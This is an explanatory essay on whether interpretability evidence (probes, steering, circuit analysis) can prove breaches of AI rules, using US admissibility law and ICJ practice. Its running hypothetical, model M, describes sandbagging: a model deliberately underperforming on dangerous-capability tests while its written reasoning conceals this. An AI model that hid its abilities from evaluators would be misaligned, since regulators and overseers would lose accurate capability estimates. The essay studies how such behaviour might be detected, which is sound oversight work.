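# Interpretability evidence in AI compliance disputes: admissibility and reliability

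## What is interpretability evidence, and which disputes would turn on it?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations a model performs between receiving text and producing it. Its methods read or alter those computations. Researchers use the results to support claims that a transcript alone rarely settles, for instance that a model recognised a test, or that it gave an answer while internally representing that answer as false. Such a result becomes interpretability evidence, or internal evidence, when someone puts it before a decision-maker. Behavioural evidence comes from what a model wrote or did, in tests or in use, including any reasoning it wrote out before answering.

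A compliance dispute is a proceeding before a court, regulator or treaty body over whether an AI developer or a state broke a binding rule or commitment. A breach finding is the decision-maker's formal conclusion that the developer or state did so.

### From text to activations and back

A language model produces text through a long series of arithmetic operations. Josh Batson, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, explains them to a legal audience in Frazier, Batson and Patja's *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (2025). The model turns each word into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a network of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes some of the numbers, adds, multiplies, applies a threshold and passes the result to other neurons. The network's final output is a list of scores, one for every word that could come next. The system picks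 a high-scoring word, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A model processes text using two sets of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are multipliers that training has fixed, and they stay the same whatever the text. The activations are the numbers the model computes for one particular text, and they are lost unless somebody records them. A saved transcript of last year's test contains no activations, so an analyst who needs them for a case has to run the same text through the same weights again.

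No engineer decided what any given activation should mean. Batson says that combinations of neurons matter more than single ones, so the methods below mostly look for patterns across many neurons rather than for one neuron that recognises, say, legal questions.

### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict some property of a text or of how the model handles it. To detect lying, an analyst might record activations from a thousand answers in which the model told the truth and a thousand in which it stated something false because it was instructed to. She then fits a simple formula, often just a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ of the activations $h$, that gives high scores to the false answers and low scores to the true ones. The probe scores each new answer, and a threshold turns the score into "lying" or "not lying". The formula will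 use whatever separates the two sets of answers, so if the false answers were also longer, the probe may be detecting length instead of lying.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns drawn from a large stock. Researchers call these patterns features. They look at which texts activate each feature and name it according to their own judgement of what those texts have in common. Batson's example is a feature for the tennis player Serena Williams.

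Probes and sparse autoencoders only read a model's activations, while steering changes them during a run to see how the output changes. Batson's team gave a model the opening line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model finished with a line ending in "rabbit". A rabbit feature was active before the second line had begun. When the team switched it off, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", the line ended in "green". Batson had commissioned the experiment expecting the model to select its rhyme only when it reached the last word.

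Circuit analysis tries to find the subset of components and connections that produces a behaviour. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin", it may have worked through Texas to get there, or it may have seen that exact question in training. The answer is the same either way, so a circuit analyst looks for components that represent Texas and for their connections to the answer. One way to test the proposed circuit is activation patching. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes this as copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one. Here the corrupted run might name a city in another state. If copying the activations of a handful of components brings "Austin" back, those components probably carry the relevant information.

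A tribunal may need interpretability evidence, and not just the model's own account, because a model can describe its own workings incorrectly without lying. Batson's team also looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds two numbers. Asked for its method, the model described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one. Inside the model, the team found parallel paths, one working out the final digit while others estimated the size of the sum. Training had taught the model to add and, separately, how people talk about adding. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a philosophical paper on when a machine's words can count as evidence, accordingly sets a demanding condition. Researchers must identify the inner state independently of the reports it is supposed to explain, and intervene on that state while keeping the prompt fixed.

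### Outcome rules, and rules about knowledge or purpose

Many AI rules concern only what happened. Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. To prove a breach, an authority must show that the system produces such images and that somebody placed it on the market. The duties to have chatbots identify themselves as automated and to publish a summary of training data work the same way. Examining the model's internals would add expense and expert disagreement without helping to show whether these rules were broken.

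Other rules depend on knowledge, purpose or concealment. Criminal liability, for example, generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable mental state, as Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* sets out. But that mental state belongs to a person or a company, and a model's activations do not show what its maker's managers knew. Their emails might, and a probe result they had read before release would also bear on their knowledge, though as a document in their files. Evidence from a model's internals is properly used where the rule makes something about the model itself an element of the breach.

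European rules already contain language of this kind. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the safety chapter of an EU code that makers of the most advanced general-purpose models can use to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Its definition of "deception" includes a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing". A low score alone cannot establish this, so someone has to show that the model detected the evaluation and that the detection affected its score.

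Even here, outward signs can establish a lot. Courts routinely infer hidden facts from conduct, and it is debatable whether legal intent requires an inner state at all. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a 2019 case in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused a rival of using its stolen code but had no way to compare the two programs. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have built the rival's advanced driving capabilities independently in ten weeks, and the court found that enough for a preliminary injunction. Internal evidence becomes hard to replace when a model would have produced the same transcript whether or not the allegation about it were true.

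### Model M

In a hypothetical dispute of that sort, a binding rule forbids developers to release a model that deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with building a biological weapon. Researchers call this behaviour sandbagging. A developer releases its new model, M, after it scores low on these tests. The regulator suspects that M could have scored far higher.

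The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising research on sandbagging, notes that a misaligned model's written reasoning often refers to "sabotage" or "manipulation". M's reasoning contains no such references. The regulator's analysts therefore run M on ordinary questions, sometimes instructing it to do its best and sometimes to fail on purpose, and train a probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. They then repeat the dangerous-capability test and apply the probe to M's activations. On most questions the probe's score falls on the deliberate-failure side, and the regulator offers this result as proof of breach.

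The developer says that M scored low because it cannot do the tasks. There are other innocent explanations. The test software may have had a bug, or M may have refused some questions because of its safety training. The Code lists both software bugs and refusals as things that can artificially lower a capability estimate. An open refusal is a kind of underperformance, arguably a deliberate one, but hardly anyone would call it concealment. To support a breach finding, the probe has to distinguish hidden, deliberate failure from all of these, and every failure in its training data was instructed. The probe's reading alone cannot show whether M's activations look the same when nobody has told it to fail, so that would have to be tested.

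The developer could commission its own analysis of M's internals and argue that M contains no mechanism for sandbagging. That claim is harder to support than a finding of one suspicious pattern, because it requires confidence that the search would have caught every form such a pattern could take. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes making credible claims about the absence of dangerous mechanisms as "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public. Sengupta and his co-authors are more hopeful about internal evidence in general. They argue that training on outputs can leave deceptive processes intact, so an audit needs causal evidence from inside the model. But they also warn of "explanation theater", meaning compelling stories about a model's internals that fail under scrutiny.

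### Who would decide

A civil or criminal court could hear the case against M's developer. Whoever brings it must first obtain the evidence, and Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, find that many claims stall at this stage. They describe a catch-22 in which a party cannot justify a request for access without information that only access would give. The best-documented parallel concerns TrueAllele, a proprietary program that analyses DNA evidence. Parties disputed access to its source code in 24 proceedings, and the court declined to order disclosure in 21. Cen and her co-authors also argue that one kind of access can sometimes substitute for another. For example, ample computing power, the ability to query the model, and user logs might together replace access to internals. A probe reading on M would be hard to replace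 this way, because queries return text and the probe needs activations.

The European Commission starts from a much stronger position. On 2 August 2026 its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it can now request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights for an evaluation, and access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The regulation's article on access does not mention probes or steering, but this wording describes both well. The access may be as broad as that of the provider's own employees. Before any fine,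 the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing, and outside technical experts whom it engages can in principle see the unredacted file. M's developer could therefore have its own specialists look for flaws in the regulator's probe.

On 29 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about model safety and independent external evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

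A treaty body is the speculative forum, because states would first have to agree on limits to AI development and then on who would judge whether each state had kept to them. If M's developer were a state laboratory, the accused would be a government, which might control the weights, the hardware and the only staff who knew the model well.

### Admissibility and weight

Internal evidence can fail on admissibility, which is whether a decision-maker may consider it at all, or on weight, which is how much it counts once admitted. In American courts, a judge decides admissibility and applies one of two tests, *Daubert* or *Frye*, to new scientific methods. A regulator that both investigates and decides cases usually admits evidence more freely, so most arguments there are likely to be about weight.

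A court can admit evidence from an imperfect method. Secretariat's *Statistics Tools Chart A Path For AI Use In Expert Testimony* (2025), from a consultancy that supplies expert witnesses, cites the US Supreme Court's 1986 ruling in *Bazemore v. Friday* for the principle that imperfections in a statistical analysis affect its weight, not its admissibility, if the analysis is scientifically valid and addresses the key variables. By that reasoning, a court could admit the reading on M and still give it very little weight.

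Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) describes two 2026 cases in which English courts gave little or no weight to evidence produced with AI. In *Cornwall Council v M and F*, a Family Court judge placed no significant weight on the evidence of a social worker who had used Microsoft Copilot to generate an entire report from her notes. *Abbott v MOD* is closer to interpretability evidence. The High Court attached no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool's output because nobody could understand how the tool had reached its results or interrogate its workings, although the court did not analyse the point at length. A probe would be easier to examine in one respect, since anyone with the activations can recompute its weighted sum. It would still be difficult to explain why those particular activations should mean "on purpose".

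### Rulings so far

A brief search on 4 December 2026 found no court or regulator that had ruled on interpretability evidence about a model's goals or knowledge. The search could have missed an unreported decision or one in another language.

The closest disputes have not tested interpretability evidence. The AI company xAI's trade secrets lawsuit against its competitor OpenAI raised the problem of proving that stolen material had shaped the inside of a model. The judge dismissed the claims before reaching that problem because xAI had not pleaded facts connecting OpenAI's own conduct to the alleged theft by former employees. In a copyright case in federal court in California, the two sides were disputing in August 2026 whether to admit testimony from an expert who says that a model memorises authors' works and styles. According to Mealey's, in *Authors* (2026), the authors told the judge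 that he easily meets the low standard for admissibility. His method uses a language model to do the testing, and the other side wants it excluded.

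## What must a new scientific method show before a court hears it?

If the regulator took M's developer to an American court, the judge would first have to decide whether to hear about the probe. The older of the two American tests comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case about an early lie detector that measured blood pressure. A federal appeals court in Washington excluded the result because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists in its field. Federal and state courts then widely adopted this standard. According to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the handbook that American judges consult on scientific evidence, a judge applying *Frye* could essentially count how many of the relevant specialists accepted the technique.

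In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave the federal courts a different test, based on reliability. Each state chooses its own test. In the disputes that Cen and colleagues collected over TrueAllele, the DNA-analysis program, Nebraska's courts applied *Daubert*, California's and New Jersey's applied the general-acceptance test from *Frye*, and Georgia and Virginia had tests of their own. The regulator's choice of court could therefore determine which test the probe has to meet. *Frye* still matters here because several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters in California.

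### What a judge looks at under *Daubert*

The plaintiffs in *Daubert* claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, caused birth defects when women took it during pregnancy. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of epidemiological studies. The trial judge applied *Frye* and excluded their testimony because specialists did not generally accept those methods for proving causation. The Supreme Court held that *Frye* was the wrong test. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which had governed expert testimony since 1975, did not mention general acceptance. The Court read the rule as requiring judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable.

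The Court suggested five factors. A judge should ask whether the technique is testable and whether anyone has tested it, since science works by framing hypotheses that experiments could falsify. Peer review and publication count in a method's favour because other specialists may catch its flaws. The Court did not require them, however, because a sound new method may not have been published yet. The judge also considers the known or potential rate of error and whether standards exist to govern the technique's use. General acceptance remains as the fifth factor. None of the five is decisive, and judges may add others, such as whether the expert has dealt with obvious alternative explanations.

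Chief Justice Rehnquist complained that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists". His complaint is partly justified for interpretability evidence, because a judge would have to form a view on whether a weighted sum of activations can distinguish a model that fails deliberately from one that lacks the ability.

When *Daubert* went back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, the court also considered whether scientists had done their research independently of any lawsuit, and trusted it more if they had. The Bendectin experts had prepared their work on causation solely for the litigation, without peer review or an explanation of their methods, so the plaintiffs lost again. The same concern applies to the regulator's probe, which its analysts trained for the case against M.

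The National Academies distinguish research on whether a drug can cause an injury at all from research on what injured a particular plaintiff, which nobody can begin before the injury comes to light. By analogy, the regulator would want published work, by people with no stake in the case, on whether probes can detect hidden deliberate failure in models generally, but it could still use a probe reading of M produced for the lawsuit.

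### From the data to the opinion

Even an expert with a respectable method can reach a conclusion that the data do not support. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), a man with lung cancer blamed his exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. His experts cited a study in which infant mice given PCBs developed a different kind of cancer. No study had replicated that result in adult mice or other species. The experts also cited four studies of people. Two found no statistically significant link, one did not mention PCBs, and the fourth involved people who had also been exposed to other carcinogens. The Supreme Court saw an "analytical gap" between these studies and the experts' opinion, and it upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude that opinion.

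M's probe has the same kind of gap, because the failures in its training data were instructed and the ones the regulator alleges were not.

Justice Stevens dissented on this part of *Joiner*. He thought the majority had rejected the studies one at a time, when an expert could properly draw a conclusion from all of them together with the patient's records. A regulator with a probe reading, a steering experiment and some odd test scores would want to make the same argument. The strength of that argument should depend on whether the pieces of evidence share a weakness. For example, a probe and a steering experiment that both use the same instructed failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

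An interpretability researcher cannot avoid the reliability requirement by offering expert judgement instead of science, because *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) held that the requirement covers every kind of expert. The Court also held that an expert must work in court with the same intellectual rigour as in ordinary professional life. The expert in that case wanted to testify that a defect had caused a tyre blowout. He had ruled out other causes with a four-factor test of his own devising, and he discounted signs of improper inflation that the test had turned up. The Court observed that nobody had argued he would have reached the same conclusion in a report to Michelin, his former employer. Researchers routinely use similar judgement when they name the features of a sparse autoencoder. A researcher who wrote in a paper that a feature "may relate to" deception would have trouble justifying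 testimony that it is the deception feature.

The federal rule-makers wrote these decisions into Rule 702 in 2000 and amended it again effective 1 December 2023. Under the current rule, if the other side objects, the party offering an expert must show that the requirements are more likely than not met. The expert must be qualified and have something helpful to add. The testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data and come from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

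The committee behind the 2023 amendment explained that many courts had wrongly left it to the jury to weigh whether the expert had enough data and had applied the method properly. The judge should have decided both points first. The regulator therefore cannot rely on the *Bazemore* principle, that imperfections in an analysis affect only its weight, until the judge has found the probe reliable enough to admit.

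The "more likely than not" standard applies here to the method's reliability. At this stage the regulator does not have to prove that M sandbagged, and the judge could also admit the developer's expert, even if that expert contradicts the regulator's. The 2023 amendment also directs judges to stop experts from overstating their results. A judge might admit testimony that M's activations resembled those from instructed failures, but not testimony that M "was hiding its abilities".

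Britain requires more of the validation to happen before trial. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) describes a statutory code that the Forensic Science Regulator issued in 2023. The code requires practitioners to validate a forensic method and to keep technical records so that another competent practitioner can reproduce the work. Part 19 of the Criminal Procedure Rules separately requires expert evidence to be objective, unbiased and sufficiently reliable. Under this system, somebody should have validated M's probe before a judge saw it. However, Part 19 applies only to criminal cases, so it did not cover the AI-assisted evidence in *Cornwall Council* and *Abbott*. Many international tribunals exclude hardly any evidence.

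### Courts and lie detectors

American courts have mostly kept out earlier techniques that were said to read inner states, such as the blood-pressure test in *Frye*. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that bans polygraph evidence from military trials, even when the accused wants to use a favourable result. It did so partly because scientists did not agree on whether the polygraph works. A rule-maker can therefore exclude a whole technique without waiting for judges to examine it case by case.

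*United States v. Semrau* (2012) is the most useful precedent for M, because lie detection by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) looked much better in the laboratory than the polygraph's reputation would suggest. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors charged him with billing public health insurance for more expensive services than his doctors had performed. He said he had acted in good faith, and offered as support the result of an fMRI lie detection test, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. Steven Laken, whose company Cephos sold the test, scanned him free of charge. Judge Stranch, writing for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the trial court's decision to exclude the result.

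Laken had a respectable case on testing and publication. He and other researchers had run a series of studies in which volunteers "stole" a ring or a watch and then answered questions about it in the scanner. They used the results to identify the brain regions most consistently active during deception, and they published several peer-reviewed articles. Laken reported accuracy between 86% and 97%, but conceded under cross-examination that a 2009 study using a mock sabotage had produced only 71%.

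The error rates were worse than those percentages suggest. Laken himself testified to "a huge false positive problem", in which the test classed truthful people as liars around 60 to 70% of the time. In one 2009 study it recognised only 6% of truth-tellers as truthful. A single accuracy figure can hide this, because it combines the share of liars the test catches with the share of truthful people it wrongly classes as liars. *More on Semrau* (2012), a commentary on a forensic science and law blog, criticises the opinion for not making clear what each error rate referred to, but welcomes the court's recognition that one number is not enough.

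The two rates combine into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if the allegation is true than if it is false. For a "deceptive" result,

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{"deceptive"} \mid \text{lying})}{P(\text{"deceptive"} \mid \text{truthful})}$$

If the test flagged every liar and 65% of truthful people, a liar would be about 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as a truthful person (1/0.65). With the 2009 study's figure of 94%, a liar would be only about 1.06 times as likely, so a "deceptive" result would be almost no evidence of lying.

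Semrau offered the opposite result, a reading of "not deceptive", and its value depends on how often liars pass. If 6% of truthful people and 5% of liars pass, a pass is very weak evidence of truthfulness. A pass can settle the matter only if liars never get one, yet Laken's report described such a finding as "100% accurate" for a truthful person. The same reasoning applies to M. The regulator offers a reading of "deliberate failure" and has to show that its probe rarely gives that reading for honest failures, while a developer who offers a clean reading has to show that the probe rarely misses deliberate ones.

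Both courts gave most attention to another problem, that all of these rates came from the laboratory. Laken agreed that he had studied only mock scenarios and knew of no research on people accused of real crimes. His volunteers were between 18 and 50 and usually stood to win a modest sum if they fooled the test, whereas Semrau was 63 and faced prison. Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability* recounts that Judge Pham, who heard the scientific evidence in the trial court, took some of these doubts from an article Laken had co-written. Laken's article said that the laboratory did not reproduce the jeopardy of a real investigation, and that nobody knew whether the test would work on people taking medication. Pham concluded that the real-life error rate was "unknown".

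More experiments of the same kind would not have supplied that rate. To count a lie detector's mistakes, someone has to know independently who was lying. The experimenter knows this in a mock theft because they arranged it, but in a fraud case the scan is used because nobody knows. *The new lie detector test* (2012) reports that the appeals court noted testimony from a supporter of the technology about this difficulty of establishing the real-world truth.

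Pham also found that Laken had protocols for his own examinations but that the field was too young to have settled standards for real cases, a finding the psychologist Yarkoni quotes in a blog post about the trial-level ruling. Semrau's first scan, about the billing codes, came out "not deceptive", but his second, about charges for a particular medical test, came out "deceptive". Laken attributed the second result to fatigue, shortened the questions and scanned Semrau again two weeks later, and this time the result was "not deceptive". Fatigue may be the right explanation, since another study had found that it cut accuracy by almost 25 percentage points. But an examiner who can retest after an unwelcome result needs a rule, set beforehand, about when retesting is allowed. The Sixth Circuit also held that Semrau's testing was not consistent with the tests in the research studies.

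On general acceptance, Quimbee's summary of *United States v. Semrau* for law students says the scientific literature suggested that fMRI was not yet ready for use as a lie detector.

The Sixth Circuit gave a second, independent ground for exclusion under Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. The prosecution had not known about the test in advance and could not suggest questions or watch. The result also covered Semrau's answers only as a group, so Laken could not say whether Semrau had told the truth on any particular question, or how many lies he could have told and still passed. The regulator's reading, in which M looks deliberate on "most questions", has a similar defect if the charge depends on a few of them.

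Semrau's test also resembled M's because a display in the scanner told him whether to lie or tell the truth on each question, and the analysts told M when to fail.

In other respects a model is an easier subject than a person. It does not tire, and analysts with the right weights can run the same text through it again. Researchers can also train a model to have a known hidden behaviour and count how often a probe finds it, which Laken had no equivalent way to do. The gap between laboratory and real case may therefore be narrower for probes, but it remains. As with the mock thefts, the laboratory version may not resemble the real one, because a model trained to sandbag may differ from one that came to do so without anyone intending it.

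The Sixth Circuit accepted that advances in fMRI, or in a technology "not yet envisioned", might one day change the balance under Rule 403. Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2012) reproduces this closing passage.

### What the judges' handbook says about AI

The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies published the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* on 31 December 2025, with a new chapter on AI. In that chapter, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, Baker and Hobart (2025) say they knew of no court that had yet applied the *Daubert* factors to AI. They wrote mainly about AI outputs that a party offers as evidence, such as a face match or a diagnosis, whereas in M's case the AI model is the thing under examination. But a probe is itself a small machine-learning system, so nearly all of their advice applies to it.

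They recommend applying the factors to each application separately, and they do not expect a single leading case to settle the matter as happened with DNA. To assess testing, a court has to identify the component in question, which could be the algorithm, its training data or the whole system, and then find something to measure it against. A diagnostic program can be checked against whether the patient has a tumour, but there is no such fixed comparison for a program that predicts reoffending, partly because prison itself may change what the person does next. Intent in a model seems closer to the reoffending case, at least outside experiments in which the researchers put it there.

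Baker and Hobart illustrate peer review with a Stanford algorithm that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis and did better than doctors. Outside reviewers discovered that it was also using marks at the edge of the image that showed which type of machine had taken it. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to visit a doctor's office, so the algorithm scored an image higher when it recognised one. A probe that detects the length of an answer instead of a lie would have the same flaw. Baker and Hobart doubt that peer review is credible unless the reviewers see the algorithm, its weights and the data behind it.

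They advise judges to ask whether the developers measured error rates on the population at issue or in an idealised laboratory, the same problem that arose in *Semrau*. They also note that operational standards for AI are voluntary so far. On acceptance, they distinguish a field from its applications. Many engineers accept facial recognition in principle but distrust a given system. Interpretability researchers could likewise agree that probes are useful but disagree about whether a particular probe shows sandbagging. "General acceptance" is even harder to establish when a field's methods change quickly.

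Dellefave, a litigator who summarised the chapter for other lawyers, advises anyone offering AI evidence to have an expert who can speak credibly about the AI's design, training, validation and accuracy. If a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert, proposed Rule 707 (reproduced in Shelton, 2025) would hold that evidence to the reliability standards of Rule 702.

### Does the choice of test matter?

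The factors help only if the other side can check the answers. In 24 disputes over TrueAllele, Cen and colleagues found little sign that *Daubert* courts were readier than *Frye* courts to order disclosure of the program's code, even though *Daubert* explicitly mentions testing and error rates. State courts applying *Frye* refused disclosure in 12 of 13 cases, and courts applying *Daubert* refused it in three of four. Georgia's courts, which use a test resembling *Frye*, refused it in all four cases, and Virginia's, which use a hybrid test, refused it in two of three. In *State v. Simmer* (2019), the Nebraska Supreme Court applied *Daubert* and still declined to require independent testing of the source code.

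Four *Daubert* cases are too few to show that the test makes no difference, and these rulings concerned access, not admissibility. Still, two cases under *Frye* suggest that other things mattered more than the test. In *Chubbs*, a California court thought that the defence could assess TrueAllele from patents, published articles and validation studies. In *Pickett*, a New Jersey court noted that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies before it, and it ordered disclosure. The defence there could also point to FST, a similar DNA program. An audit of its code had revealed that it dropped certain weakly informative parts of the DNA. Nobody could have spotted this from the documentation, and it was later found to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

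All three courts that ordered disclosure had heard arguments of this kind about hidden errors in comparable software, and all three rulings are among the more recent. Cen and her co-authors suggest that any trend may follow the date of the ruling rather than the legal standard.

In M's case, each side holds something the other needs. The regulator has the probe, and a published description of the method would not reveal which training texts the analysts used or where they set the threshold. The developer has the weights, and nobody can repeat the reading without them. Baker and Hobart are sceptical of parties who claim trade secrecy over evidence they want to use themselves. They generally think a court should either protect the secret with an order or refuse to admit the evidence.

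### The *Daubert* factors as questions about a model

A judge would need to apply the factors differently to each kind of internal evidence. A probe can give a false alarm, steering can create the behaviour it seems to reveal, and a circuit can leave out part of what produces the behaviour.

| *Daubert* factor | Probe | Steering result | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Has anyone tried it on models that fail deliberately without an instruction, where the testers knew the truth? | Does a random change of the same size alter the output just as much? | Does the behaviour stop when analysts disable the circuit, and survive when they disable everything else? |
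| Peer review and publication | Have outsiders searched the training texts for shortcuts, such as the length of the answers? | Did reviewers see every change that the analysts tried, or only those that worked? | Has a second team, working independently on the same model, found the same circuit? |
| Error rate | How often does it flag inability, a refusal or a software bug as deliberate failure, and how often does it miss the real thing? | How often does steering produce the suspicious behaviour in a model that does not otherwise have it? | How often does the method yield a plausible circuit for an explanation that is false? |
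| Standards and controls | Did the analysts fix the training data and the threshold before they saw M's results? | What rule sets the strength of the change, and what counts as an effect? | How much of the behaviour must a circuit reproduce, and who sets that figure? |
| General acceptance | Do specialists accept such a score as evidence of intent, or only as evidence that the activations differ? | Do they accept that behaviour under steering shows how the model works without it? | Do they accept that a circuit found on a few prompts describes the model on others? |

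## How do international tribunals weigh science that the parties contest?

International tribunals usually admit whatever the parties file and decide afterwards how much weight to give it. If M's developer were a state laboratory and another state complained about M under a treaty, the judges would almost certainly see the probe reading. An American judge would hear arguments about error rates and laboratory conditions before trial to decide whether to admit the reading, but an international tribunal would consider them when deciding how much weight it deserves.

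One drawback is that a tribunal may never say what it thinks of a method. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, Argentina and Uruguay filed a vast amount of scientific material with the International Court of Justice (2010), the UN court that decides disputes between states. A judge asked them how the Court should weigh it. Argentina proposed considering each author's independence and the report's quality, including its completeness and the accuracy of its data. Uruguay urged caution about reports that experts had written for the case, and wanted "special weight" for those from competent international organisations, such as the International Finance Corporation, which was lending money to the project. The Court adopted neither proposal. It said it could decide the case without a general discussion of the experts' reliability, and would determine the facts for itself.

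### Who explains the science to the judges

Most experts work for one of the parties. Those who testify as experts make a formal declaration to the Court and take questions from the other side and the judges, while those who speak as members of a party's legal team do neither.

Under Article 50 of its Statute, the Court can also commission an inquiry or expert opinion from any person or body at any time, and the parties may comment on the result. In the *Corfu Channel* case of the late 1940s, the United Kingdom claimed that Albania must have seen somebody laying mines off its coast, so the Court sent three naval experts to assess visibility there.

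Finally, the Court has taken advice in private. The *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010) objects to these "experts fantômes", or phantom experts, and quotes Robert Jennings, a former president of the Court, who wrote that the Court had often employed cartographers, hydrographers and others without telling the public or even the parties. The Court's registrar described such advisers as temporary staff who swear confidentiality and whose conclusions stay secret. In M's case, a private adviser might tell the judges that probes of this type mostly detect the length of an answer. The complaining state would not know to reply that its analysts had controlled for length.

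Some lawyers worry that court-appointed experts will end up deciding the case. *Scientific Fact-finding at the International Court of Justice* (2016) reproduces Judge Yusuf's answer from his declaration in *Pulp Mills*. In his view, the expert clarifies the facts and says whether the methods behind them are scientifically valid, and the judges decide how much those facts prove. This division of labour makes sense for river chemistry but less so for M, because an expert who declares that the probe validly detects deliberate failure has settled most of the dispute.

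### Pulp Mills and the preference for data

Uruguay had authorised a pulp mill on the river that forms its border with Argentina. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform, notify and negotiate, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution.

Several scientists addressed the Court as counsel, and some of them had helped prepare the reports in evidence. The Court said they would have been more useful as expert witnesses, whom the other side could question. Greenwood (2010), in *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood*, more bluntly called the practice unhelpful to the Court and unfair to the opposing party, although both sides had done it.

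The International Court of Justice said it would "principally weigh and evaluate the data" and give less attention to the parties' conflicting interpretations. This worked well for the claim about dissolved oxygen in the river. Argentina relied on an average of 3.8 milligrams per litre, below the minimum of 5.6. Uruguay replied that this figure measured the demand for oxygen, which is a different quantity. The Court compared other measurements, including Argentina's own, found that they were above the minimum, and rejected the claim.

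The same approach worked less well for an algal bloom in February 2009. The two states agreed that nutrient levels in the river were high before and after the bloom, and that warmth, slow or reversed currents and high nutrient levels help algae grow. They disagreed about whether the mill had caused the bloom. Uruguay blamed sewage from the crowds at a carnival upstream. The Court said only that nobody had established the mill's role to its satisfaction.

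M's case is more like the bloom. Two teams with access to M's weights should get almost the same probe scores, but they could still disagree about what the scores mean. A tribunal that concentrated on the data could catch a mislabelled file or an arithmetic mistake, but it would not settle whether M had failed on purpose.

Al-Khasawneh and Simma thought the majority's whole method was flawed. They argued that a court needs expert help to decide whether a two-dimensional or a three-dimensional model is right for a river, and that the majority had used the burden of proof to make Argentina substantiate claims the judges could not fully understand. A tribunal that could not follow the evidence about M could likewise rule that the complaining state had not proved its case. Most readers would take this as a finding about M, when it reflected the judges' own uncertainty.

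Greenwood was satisfied with how the Court had assessed the evidence. The Court placed the burden of proof on whichever party asserts a fact. It rejected Argentina's argument that a precautionary treaty reverses this rule, but added that the accused state should help by providing evidence in its possession. Argentina also complained that Uruguay had much better access to information about the mill. The Court did not accept this complaint, because Argentina had taken many measurements of its own and could see Uruguay's. A state that complained about M would have a better argument about unequal access. Argentina could sample the water from its own side of the river, but nobody outside the laboratory can record M's activations unless the laboratory provides the weights.

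### Whaling and the reasonableness of a design

Four years later, in its *Whaling in the Antarctic* judgment, the International Court of Justice ruled on a scientific programme without deciding whether the science was good. The international whaling convention lets a state issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpback whales a year under a programme called JARPA II. Australia argued that this was really commercial whaling.

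This time the experts appeared as experts, under a procedure that Devaney (2021) describes in *Reappraising The Role of Experts in Recent Cases Before the International Court*. They submitted written opinions. At the hearing, each gave evidence for the side that had called him, faced up to an hour of cross-examination, and then took questions from the judges. Australia's two experts began by answering their own side's questions, while Japan's expert, Lars Walløe, read out a prepared statement. Australia's barrister then reminded Walløe that he had received a high Japanese honour and had worked with Japanese scientists on parts of the programme's design. Devaney thinks this cast doubt on Walløe's reliability.

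Walløe's concessions about the science probably did Japan more harm. He said Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they chose the number of whales. He called the plan for fin whales "not very well conceived" and the six-year research period "arbitrary". The Court cited all three remarks.

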